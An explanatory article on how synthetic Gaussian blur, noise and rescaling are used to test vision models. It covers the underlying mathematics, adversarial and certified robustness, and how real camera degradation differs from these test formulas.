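# Gaussian blur, pixel noise and rescaling as stand-ins for real-world image degradation in tests of vision models

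## What blur, noise and rescaling do to an image, and why they are used as tests

Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and rescaling are three simple operations on the pixels of a digital image. Computer vision researchers apply them to good photographs and count how many more mistakes a model makes in recognising or describing the altered versions than the originals. They usually want to know how the model will cope with the poor photographs that people actually take.

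Suppose someone photographs a chalkboard menu in a dim restaurant, slightly misses the focus, and sends the picture through a messaging app that shrinks it to save data. The missed focus spreads the light from each point of the board over several pixels, and Gaussian blur imitates this by mixing every pixel with its neighbours. Because the sensor caught little light, its readings scatter around the true brightness, and Gaussian noise imitates the scatter by adding a random number to every pixel value. The app reduces the number of pixels, and rescaling in a test reproduces this almost exactly because the tester uses the same kind of software as the app.

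*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of such tests. The paper makes much the same pairings, linking Gaussian noise to low light, defocus blur to missed focus, and pixelation to enlarging a low-resolution image. A degradation that software applies to an existing image is called a synthetic corruption.

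### The image as an array of numbers

A digital colour photograph with $H$ rows and $W$ columns is an $H \times W \times 3$ array of numbers, with three numbers at each position for red, green and blue. In the standard colour format that Pillow's *Concepts* describes (Pillow is a common Python image library), each number takes 8 bits and runs from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which makes the formulas easier to read.

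Blur, noise and rescaling all treat the three colours alike, so one row of one colour is enough to show what they do. This one crosses the chalkboard:

$$0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.9,\; 0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.9,\; 0.9$$

The board is dark, the fourth pixel is a chalk stroke one pixel wide, and the last two pixels belong to the white frame.

### Gaussian blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The mathematical name for this sliding weighted average is convolution, and the list of weights is the kernel. For a row $x$ and a kernel $w$, the new row is

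$$y[i] = \sum_k w[k]\, x[i-k], \qquad w[k] \propto e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The weights follow the bell curve of the normal distribution, whose only setting is its width σ, measured in pixels. Software divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 and the picture keeps its overall brightness. In two dimensions, the curve is the product of two one-dimensional bell curves, one horizontal and one vertical, as W3C's *Gaussian Blur* notes. The curve never reaches zero, so a program has to cut it off somewhere. SciPy, a scientific computing library, cuts it off at 4σ by default.

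With σ = 1 and a cut-off at two pixels, the weights are about 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. The chalk stroke has dark board for two pixels on either side, so its new value is 0.403 × 0.9 + 0.597 × 0.1 = 0.42. Doing the same along the whole row (and mirroring it at the ends, where the kernel runs out of pixels) gives

$$0.10,\; 0.14,\; 0.30,\; 0.42,\; 0.34,\; 0.38,\; 0.66,\; 0.86.$$

The stroke has lost more than half its brightness, and the dark gap between the stroke and the frame has almost closed. Gaussian blur is deterministic, so the same picture and the same σ always give the same result.

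### Gaussian noise

Adding noise leaves the neighbours out of it. Every pixel value gets its own random number, independent of all the others:

$$y[i] = \mathrm{clip}\big(x[i] + \varepsilon[i],\, 0,\, 1\big), \qquad \varepsilon[i] \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here σ is an amount of brightness, not a distance as it was for blur. Clipping means that the program sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, because a pixel can't be blacker than black. With σ = 0.1, a typical set of eight draws might be +0.05, −0.12, +0.03, +0.14, −0.02, +0.09, −0.07 and +0.16. The chalkboard row becomes

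$$0.15,\; 0,\; 0.13,\; 1,\; 0.08,\; 0.19,\; 0.83,\; 1.$$

The stroke is still there and sharp, but the board around it is no longer even. Three of the eight values hit the limit of the pixel range and were clipped. Clipping is common in very dark and very bright areas, and it makes the noise there lopsided, because a pure white pixel can only get darker.

### Rescaling

Rescaling is the least uniform of the three, because the word covers several methods and two directions. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks the usual procedure into four steps. The program finds where each new pixel would sit on the old grid, gathers the old pixels near that spot, gives each a weight that depends on its distance, and adds up the weighted values. In a formula, with $p_n$ for the position of new pixel $n$ on the old grid,

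$$y[n] = \frac{\sum_m x[m]\; u\big((p_n - m)/r\big)}{\sum_m u\big((p_n - m)/r\big)}.$$

The number $r$ stretches the weighting function $u$. It equals the shrinking factor when the image gets smaller and 1 when the image gets larger. The methods differ in $u$, for which Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, give the standard definitions:

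- Nearest-neighbour copies the closest old pixel and ignores the rest.
- Area averaging, also known as the box filter, takes the plain mean of the old pixels that the new one covers.
- Bilinear uses a triangle, $u(s) = \max(1-|s|, 0)$, so that weight falls off in a straight line with distance.
- Bicubic uses a smooth curve made of two cubic pieces. For $|s|<1$ it is $(\alpha+2)|s|^3-(\alpha+3)|s|^2+1$, and for $1<|s|<2$ it is $\alpha|s|^3-5\alpha|s|^2+8\alpha|s|-4\alpha$, with α commonly at −0.5, −0.75 or −1. The outer piece is negative.

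Halving the chalkboard row puts each new pixel midway between two old ones. The bilinear weights are then 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Nearest-neighbour has a tie to break and keeps either the odd or the even pixels. The results, with the end pixels repeated where a kernel overhangs the row, are:

| Method | The row at half its length |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, odd pixels | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 |
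| Nearest-neighbour, even pixels | 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 |
| Area averaging | 0.10, 0.50, 0.10, 0.90 |
| Bilinear | 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.80 |
| Bicubic, α = −0.5 | 0.07, 0.44, 0.24, 0.84 |

Nearest-neighbour either deletes the chalk stroke or keeps it at full brightness and doubles its width relative to the row, depending on where the stroke fell on the grid. On a fine regular texture, these errors add up to patterns that were never in the scene, which is called aliasing. Averaging pixels before discarding any reduces it. Bicubic's negative weights make the first pixel, at 0.07, darker than anything in the original row.

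Averaging only helps if the kernel is wide enough. An image that shrinks eightfold needs a kernel eight times as wide, hence the factor $r$. Parmar and colleagues found that Pillow widens its kernels accordingly, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not with their default settings at the time. An unwidened bilinear kernel averages two original pixels when the shrinking factor is even and copies one when it is odd. Two researchers can therefore both report "bilinear" downscaling and have tested quite different images.

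Enlarging an image discards nothing, but it can't restore detail lost in shrinking. Take the area-averaged row 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and double its length. Nearest-neighbour interpolation repeats each value: 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9. Bilinear interpolation fills in a ramp: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9. Neither recovers a stroke of brightness 0.9 that averaging reduced to 0.5. Shrinking by area averaging and then enlarging with nearest-neighbour is called pixelation. It produces flat blocks and leaves the image at its original size with less detail.

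Benchmarks sometimes test downsampling, upsampling and pixelation separately. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, downsamples images to as little as 0.15 of their original scale, upsamples them by a factor of up to 6, and pixelates them at scales down to 0.2.

Shocher shows that halving an image's size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. On the chalkboard row, two bilinear halvings give 0.238 and 0.563, whereas a single bilinear quartering gives 0.225 and 0.575. The difference is small, but it is relevant to the restaurant photograph, which is reduced once in the app and usually again when the model's software fits it to the model's input size.

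### Why testers like these operations

Researchers test vision models with synthetic blur, noise and rescaling mainly because it takes less work than building a test set of naturally degraded images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that naturally degraded images have to be newly collected and then labeled. Corrupting images that already have labels avoids both steps. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* corrupts an image with a single function call, which takes the image, the name of the corruption and a severity.

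A second advantage is that a tester can increase blur or noise in steps and see where a model begins to fail, which is harder to do with found photographs. But tests don't share a common scale of severity. In the ImageNet-C code that the software library YAMLE adapts, the five levels of Gaussian noise for ordinary-sized images have σ from 0.08 to 0.38. Saxena and colleagues set their low, middle and high levels at 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, so their "high" falls between the two mildest ImageNet-C levels. A claim that a model withstands severe noise therefore means little without the σ. A claim about blur also needs the image size, because a σ of 2 pixels degrades a thumbnail far more than a full-size photograph.

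The tests are also repeatable, even the random ones. Saxena and colleagues derived the random seed for each image from its position in the dataset, so every model received the same noise on the same image. Differences in score therefore can't come from one model getting easier noise than another.

Finally, these corruptions are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, since a blurred photograph of a menu still shows a menu. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) chose its corruptions partly for this reason. It kept defocus blur and Gaussian noise but dropped motion and zoom blur, which may change what a picture means (a parked car with motion blur looks like a moving one). Small details are less likely to survive. One question asked what a sheep had on it, and the correct answer was a tag on its ear. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, answered correctly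 on the clean photograph, but at the second level of noise it answered that there was nothing unusual, with 95% confidence both times. The sheep still has a tag, but the question is fair for the noisy picture only if a person could still find the tag there, which can't be determined from the label.

### The assumption behind the tests

The convenience of synthetic corruptions matters only if a model that withstands them also withstands the real faults they imitate. Laugros and colleagues describe using them as a proxy for real faults, and note that earlier experiments disagreed about whether this works. Part of the difficulty is that "works" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

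1. **Same ranking.** If model A beats model B on synthetic blur, A also beats B on photographs with real blur. Someone choosing between two models needs no more than this.
2. **Same size of loss.** If synthetic blur costs a model ten points of accuracy, real blur of matching strength costs it about ten points. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to use on poor images needs this one. It can fail while the ranking holds: if real blur cost both models thirty points more than the test suggested, the better model would still be the better model, and both might be useless.
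3. **Same remedy.** A change that improves a model's score on the synthetic test, such as training it on noisy images, also improves its results on real ones. Developers rely on this, and it can fail even when the first two hold for existing models, because a model trained on one exact formula may learn to cope with that formula and little else.

A natural distribution shift is any difference between training and test images that comes from how people took or collected unmodified pictures, including unusual viewpoints, new backgrounds and drawings in place of photographs. Natural degradation is the narrower case in which the picture itself is poor, for example because of camera shake or sensor noise. Laugros and colleagues use "natural corruptions" in the broad sense, and the five natural test sets in their comparison include hand-drawn sketches and objects at odd angles. There is little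 reason to expect a model's performance on Gaussian noise to predict how it handles a sketch. If it doesn't, that is evidence against noise as a measure of general robustness, but very weak evidence about whether noise can stand in for dim light.

### Corruption and attack

A separate line of research alters images on purpose to fool a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the line between average and worst case. For a model $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$ and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is the average accuracy

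$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is the share of images on which the model stays right whatever small change $\delta$ an opponent picks, up to some size limit $b$:

$$P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le b\big).$$

Gaussian noise is drawn without reference to the model, whereas an adversarial perturbation is found by searching for a change that makes one particular model perform worse. Such a perturbation can succeed while being too faint for a person to notice. Rescaling can also be used adversarially. Parmar and colleagues mention "scaling attacks", in which someone hides a second picture in the pixels that a poorly filtered reduction will keep, so that it appears when software shrinks the image. The tests discussed here concern unintended faults, such as those introduced when a messaging app shrinks a photo.

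### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Many recent tests use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Most work in roughly the same way. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe each patch and its surroundings. A connector, which may be a small network or something more elaborate, then converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The BLIP family, for example, uses a module called a Q-Former together with cross-attention, a mechanism by which one set of vectors draws information from another (*Response Wide Shut?*, 2025). The language model produces its answer from the converted vectors and the words of the question. Encoders differ in the image sizes they accept. *Edge Reliability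 Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts SigLIP-400M, which works at a fixed resolution, with Qwen2.5-VL, which adapts to the image, and hypothesizes that the fixed kind loses fine detail to blur more readily. Resizing also changes the test. If a tester blurs a photograph 2,000 pixels wide with σ = 2 and the software then shrinks it to 400 pixels wide, the blur that reaches the encoder has a σ of only about 0.4 pixels.

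## What mathematics predicts about the three operations

Blur, noise and rescaling follow short formulas, so much of their effect on an image can be predicted before testing a model. The usual method treats an image as a sum of waves and uses the Fourier transform to calculate the strength of each. A row of pixels that shifts smoothly between light and dark at regular intervals is a wave, and its spatial frequency is the number of cycles per pixel. At 0.05 cycles per pixel the pattern repeats every 20 pixels, and at 0.25 it repeats every 4. The highest frequency a row of pixels can hold is 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate. In a photo of a chalkboard, the board's overall shape depends mostly on low frequencies, while a one-pixel chalk stroke needs high ones to look thin.

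### What happens to fine and coarse detail

Suppose a wave $\cos(2\pi f m)$ runs along a row, where $m$ counts pixels. Blurring it with the weights $w$ gives

$$\sum_k w[k]\cos\big(2\pi f(m-k)\big)=\cos(2\pi f m)\sum_k w[k]\cos(2\pi f k).$$

Expanding the cosine also produces sine terms, but they cancel because the weights are the same to the left and to the right. The blurred wave therefore keeps its frequency and position and only gets weaker. For a bell curve of width σ, the remaining sum is very nearly

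$$B(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps about 82% of the contrast of detail at 0.05 cycles per pixel, but only about 0.7% at 0.25 cycles per pixel. After this blur, stripes from pure black to pure white at 0.25 cycles per pixel would vary by less than two of the 256 brightness levels. Sharpening can't restore them properly, because rounding to whole levels has already distorted the remaining variation.

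Blurring twice multiplies two of these factors, so the squared widths add. If a photograph already has a blur equivalent to σ = 1.5 pixels and a tester blurs it with σ = 2, the combined blur is $\sqrt{1.5^2+2^2}=2.5$ pixels.

Noise works differently, because it adds waves of its own. Its strength at frequency $f$ is $\hat\varepsilon(f)=\sum_m \varepsilon[m]\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i} f m}$. Squaring this and taking the average leaves only the terms in which a pixel's noise meets itself, since the noise in different pixels is independent. For $n$ pixels,

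$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\varepsilon(f)|^2=n\sigma^2.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $f$, so the noise has equal power at every frequency, which is why engineers call it white. Clipping at black and white disturbs this slightly. The power in photographs is much less even. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels on a side, and found the power concentrated at low frequencies. A common approximation is that a photograph's power falls with the square of the frequency. The ratio of picture power to noise power is then 25 times lower at 0.25 cycles per pixel than at 0.05, so noise obscures fine detail first.

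Shrinking an image by a factor $r$ leaves one pixel where there were $r$ along each row. The new grid can hold at most 0.5 cycles per new pixel, which is $1/(2r)$ cycles per old pixel. For a fourfold reduction the limit is 0.125, and an ideal program would remove everything above it first. If the program just keeps every fourth pixel, the faster waves don't go away. A wave at 0.2 cycles per old pixel advances by 0.8 of a cycle between one kept pixel and the next, and

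$$\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.8\,n)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.2\,n)\quad\text{for every whole number } n.$$

The kept pixels are identical to those of a slower wave at 0.2 cycles per new pixel. Because of this aliasing, stripes that were 5 pixels apart now appear 20 original pixels apart.

Area averaging weakens false patterns but does not remove them. With equal weights, the same sum of cosines gives $|\sin(\pi r f)/(r\sin \pi f)|$ as the factor that multiplies a wave's strength. In a fourfold reduction, detail at 0.05 cycles per pixel keeps 94% of its strength, and detail at the 0.125 limit keeps 65%. A wave at 0.2 keeps 25% of its strength and becomes a fainter false pattern.

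Shrinking an image and enlarging it again is thus a kind of blur. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) applied both this resizing and Gaussian blur to the inputs of CLIP models, whose image and text encoders are trained to match pictures with captions. It measured the strength of the resizing as the ratio of the original width to the reduced one. At a ratio of 4, the reduced image can hold frequencies only up to 0.125 cycles per original pixel. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 halves the amplitude of a wave at that frequency, so the two treatments are roughly comparable at those settings, though the Gaussian weakens detail more gradually.

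### Why a severity needs an image size

The resizing that precedes most vision models weakens blur and, depending on the method, can also weaken noise. When software reduces a photograph from 896 pixels wide to 224, a blur of 2.5 pixels shrinks to about 0.6. With area averaging, each new pixel is the mean of a 4×4 block of old pixels. Averaging 16 independent random numbers divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{16}=4$, so noise of 0.10 falls to 0.025. If the software instead keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, the noise stays at 0.10.

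| Present at full size | After fourfold area averaging | After keeping every fourth pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2.5 pixels | about 0.6 pixels | about 0.6 pixels |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Stripes at 0.2 cycles per pixel | false stripes at 25% strength | false stripes at full strength |

These are large changes. If a tester added ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise (σ = 0.38) to the 896-pixel photograph and the software then shrank the image by averaging pixels, the model would receive noise of about σ = 0.095 (ignoring clipping), close to the benchmark's mildest level.

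Combining blur with rescaling can also mislead. A blur of 2.5 pixels reduces the stripes at 0.2 cycles per pixel to 0.7% of their strength, so an image blurred before a careless reduction has almost no false stripes, while the unblurred original has them at full strength. The blurred version may then be easier to recognise, and the tester could mistake a fault in the resizing for a model's robustness to blur.

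When software enlarges a noisy thumbnail, it spreads each pixel's error over a patch of new pixels, so the noise is no longer white at the new size. Most of the noise's power is now at low frequencies, where most of the picture's power is too.

A stated severity therefore means little without the image's size when it was corrupted, its size when it reaches the model, and the resizing method. These details are harder to track for models that accept variable image sizes.

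### Which frequencies a model depends on

Losing fine detail only matters to a model that uses it, and image classifiers do. Yin and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs with most of the frequencies removed. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a classifier still got more than 30% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories. A classifier got more than 50% right with only high frequencies left, although a person could see almost nothing in those pictures.

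Yin and colleagues made a Fourier heat map to find out which frequencies could harm a classifier's accuracy. They scaled a single wave to a fixed total strength, added it to every test image and counted the classifier's errors. They repeated this for each frequency and direction, then plotted the error rates as colours on a square map, with the lowest frequencies in the middle and the highest at the edges. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) used the same procedure and also measured how much each wave changed the output of the network's first layer.

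A classifier trained in the usual way was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added Gaussian noise made it much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to those of the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

White noise drowns out high frequencies first, so a model trained on it comes to rely on low ones. That would explain why noise training helped with some corruptions and hurt with others in earlier experiments. It should help when a corruption mainly affects high frequencies and hurt when it mainly affects low ones. Blur changes each wave by a fraction $1-B(f)$ of its strength, which is close to zero at low frequencies. Lowering the contrast weakens every wave by the same fraction, so most of the change falls at low frequencies, where photographs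 have most of their power. Fog also acts mainly there. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy on shot noise (the noise seen in low light) from 68% to 92%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on reduced contrast from 82% to 57%.

The prediction is less accurate for blur. Yin and colleagues trained one classifier behind a filter that removed high frequencies, and its accuracy on Gaussian blur was 89%, compared with 73% for the ordinary model and only 79% for a model trained with noise. In a similar experiment, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found no gain from noise training in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Accuracy was 75% before noise training and 74% after, and on motion blur it fell from 81% to 72%. One possible reason is that a network can learn to average out noise but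 still depend on sharp edges, which blur removes.

Yin and colleagues ran a more direct test by training a model on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at every frequency as the benchmark's fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, although it should have risen if the spectrum were what mattered. The heat map showed that the model had nevertheless become more robust to low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information but can't ignore low ones, which contain most of the picture. Fog's structure also seems relevant. Random noise with the same spectrum lacks that structure, because a spectrum records how strong the waves are but not how they line up. Matching the spectrum of a real fault therefore isn't enough to make training on a synthetic corruption a good remedy for it.

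Later work on larger encoders is broadly consistent with this. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared the first-layer weights of CLIP with those of a version fine-tuned on adversarial images. The fine-tuned weights were stronger at low frequencies and flat or weaker at high ones, so the first layer acts partly as a blur. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels, on a frequency-based curriculum. The encoder's heat map improved over much of the frequency range, but it became more vulnerable to waves in the mid-to-high band.

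### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Noise tests are also useful for studying changes that aren't random. Ford and colleagues worked out what a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise implies about the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier fail.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each possible answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

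Assume that the boundary near a correctly classified photograph is flat and lies at distance $d$. Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight to it, written as a vector of length 1. A noise pattern ε pushes the image over the boundary exactly when its component along $u$, which is $u\cdot\varepsilon$, is greater than $d$. This component is a weighted sum of independent normal random numbers, and the squared weights add up to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is therefore

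$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(u\cdot\varepsilon>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. If the classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise patterns are far longer than that. With $n$ numbers in the image, their typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, here 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. So 99% of random changes of length 38.8 don't cross the boundary, while a change about 170 times shorter does if it points straight at it. Random noise spreads its length over so many directions that very little of it ends up in any one of them, whereas an adversarial attack finds the direction that leads to the boundary.

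Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against them. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that caused errors 1% of the time, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ and the distance to that error were related roughly as the formula predicts. When they added noise of σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the network answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found one at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error isn't enough to estimate the distance to the nearest error overall.

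In principle the flat boundary is a strong assumption. If the boundary were instead a shell around the photograph with a radius of about 39, noise of σ = 0.1 would still cause 1% errors, but the nearest error would be about 39 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin spike of wrong answers could reach almost to the photograph without random noise ever hitting it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model departed furthest from the formula, with errors further away than its noise results implied. The formula failed more clearly for an adversarially trained model for MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset. That model resisted small changes, apparently by rounding grey pixels to black or white, but it got only 78% right under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary model, so a noise test would rank the two models in the opposite order from an adversarial test.

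The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds whatever the shape of the region where a classifier makes errors. If the classifier fails on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. However, this bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, while someone using a clean photograph wants to know the distance from the photograph itself.

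The derivation also gives a way to think about noise that isn't white. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is related, σ in the formula has to give way to $s_u$, the standard deviation of the noise along $u$:

$$\mu=\Phi(-d/s_u).$$

For white noise, $s_u$ equals σ in every direction. Other noise with the same σ in each pixel can have a much larger or smaller $s_u$, and so do much more or less harm. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested something close to this in two InternVL3 models, which answer questions about images. It limited the noise to one band of frequencies at a time and kept the average change per pixel the same. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were best at detecting faint patterns.

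Even slight processing of the noise can change a model's accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet classifier on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and found it 57% accurate when their software added the noise directly. It was only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same corruption saved with JPEG compression. People can hardly tell the two versions apart. The noise level σ was nominally the same in both, so in this case it predicted very little about the model's accuracy.

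### Turning the formula into a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* puts the same mathematics to a different use. In it, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier and build a new one that works by voting. It makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning answer has probability $p>\tfrac12$. Then no change to the image shorter than

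$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. With σ = 0.1 and $p$ = 99%, $R$ is again 0.23.

Among all classifiers that give the winning answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the one whose share falls most under a given change δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $R$. A flat boundary was an approximation in the argument about nearest errors, but in this proof it is the worst case, so the result holds for every network, whatever the shape of its boundary.

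The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, and it takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. They certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes up to length 0.5, and for 12% up to length 3. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand pixel values by 8 levels out of 255. Higher resolution helps because averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels halves the noise, as in resizing. A classifier that averages first can therefore tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the certified radius.

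None of this covers ordinary blur, because blur moves an image much too far. On the chalkboard row, the blur with σ = 1 changed eight pixels of one colour by a total distance of 0.68, about three times the radius of 0.23. A whole photograph moves much further. A model can easily withstand blur of this size, but a guarantee about distance can't prove that it does.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, got around this by voting over randomly blurred copies instead of noisy ones. The method works because squared blur widths add. If someone blurs the photograph by a squared width α and the classifier then blurs it by a random β, the result is a single blur of squared width α + β. The unwanted blur only shifts the random number, just as δ shifts the noise in the original method, so a similar proof applies. On ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, they certified correct answers for 51.6%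 against every Gaussian blur up to σ = 6. An undefended model got about 8% right when an attacker could choose the blur within that range.

Resizing is harder to certify because, as Shocher showed, two resizings in a row don't generally equal one. Li and colleagues checked many closely spaced scale factors and limited how much the image could change between them. This certified 26.4% of ImageNet images for scale changes of up to 30% in either direction. Under their strongest scaling attacks, the undefended model still got about 50% right and the certified one 36%, so the guarantee lowered accuracy considerably. The range is also mild as a test of low resolution. Shrinking by 30% removes only detail above 0.35 cycles per pixel, whereas Saxena and colleagues reduced images to as little as 0.15 of their original scale, where the limit is 0.075. The blur certificate also covers less than it may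 appear to, because its proof depends on the exact Gaussian formula, which blur from a moving camera doesn't follow.

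## How the formulas differ from what cameras do

A tester applies Gaussian blur, noise or rescaling to a finished image file. Real blur and noise enter a photograph much earlier, while the camera is still collecting light, and the camera's software then alters both. A phone taking the restaurant photograph goes through roughly these steps, though makers vary the order of the later ones:

1. The lens focuses light on the sensor. Missed focus and imperfections in the lens spread each point of the scene over several pixels.
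2. The sensor collects light for a fraction of a second. If the photographer's hand shakes, each point leaves a streak. Light also arrives as separate photons at random moments, so two identical patches of board give slightly different readings. This variation is shot noise.
3. The electronics turn the light into numbers and add read noise. A pixel that has collected all the light it can hold is saturated, and any further light goes unrecorded.
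4. Each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, so software estimates the two missing colours from nearby pixels (demosaicing). It also corrects the colour balance.
5. Denoising averages pixels that look alike, which removes noise and some real texture.
6. A tone curve brightens the dark parts of the picture.
7. Sharpening raises the contrast at edges, and of any noise that is left.
8. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.

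In a camera, noise is therefore added to an image that is already blurred. A dim, shaky photograph can have soft edges but sharp grain, whereas a test that blurs a finished photograph also smooths any grain in it. The later steps matter too, as shown by the effect of JPEG compression on Ford and colleagues' noise-trained classifier.

### Noise that depends on brightness

The standard model of sensor noise has two parts. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Suppose a signal $x$ corresponds to $x/a$ photons on average. The count then has variance $x/a$, and converting it back to signal units multiplies the variance by $a^2$, which gives $ax$. Read noise adds a Gaussian part with a constant variance $b$, so

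$$\text{variance}=a\,x+b.$$

Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, measured $a$ = 0.0001 for their camera and a read noise of 0.0009, so $b$ = 0.00000081. These values can be used to compare two pixels from the chalkboard row, the dark board at 0.1 and the chalk at 0.9. The common sRGB tone curve is $y=1.055\,x^{1/2.4}-0.055$ for all but the darkest signals. The curve magnifies small differences where it is steep, so the noise in the file is roughly the sensor noise times the curve's slope.

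| | Dark board | Chalk |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the finished file | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Signal at the sensor | 0.010 | 0.787 |
| Variance, $ax+b$ | 0.0000018 | 0.0000795 |
| Noise at the sensor (standard deviation) | 0.0013 | 0.0089 |
| Slope of the tone curve | 6.4 | 0.51 |
| Noise in the finished file | 0.0087 | 0.0045 |

At the sensor, the chalk is nearly seven times as noisy as the board, but in the finished file it is only about half as noisy as the board, because the tone curve stretches dark values and compresses bright ones. The sensor model, in which noise rises with brightness, is therefore consistent with *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019), which gives dark pixels more noise, as in real cameras' pictures. The test formula matches neither pattern, because it gives every pixel the same σ.

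The Gaussian noise used in tests is also often much stronger than camera noise in good light. Rim and colleagues estimated σ = 0.0112 for the finished images from their camera, and the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is about seven times that. Night photographs taken at high sensitivity settings are much noisier, so the benchmark's levels aren't impossible, but they aren't typical of ordinary outdoor photographs.

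### Noise that spreads to its neighbours

Demosaicing makes the noise in nearby pixels related. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the mean of the four measured green values around it. If those have independent noise of standard deviation σ, the mean has noise of σ/2, and its covariance with each neighbour is σ²/4. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma\cdot\sigma/2}=\frac12,$$

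where the test formula has zero. Colour correction then mixes red, green and blue, so that noise in one colour leaks into the others. Denoising and compression add relationships of their own.

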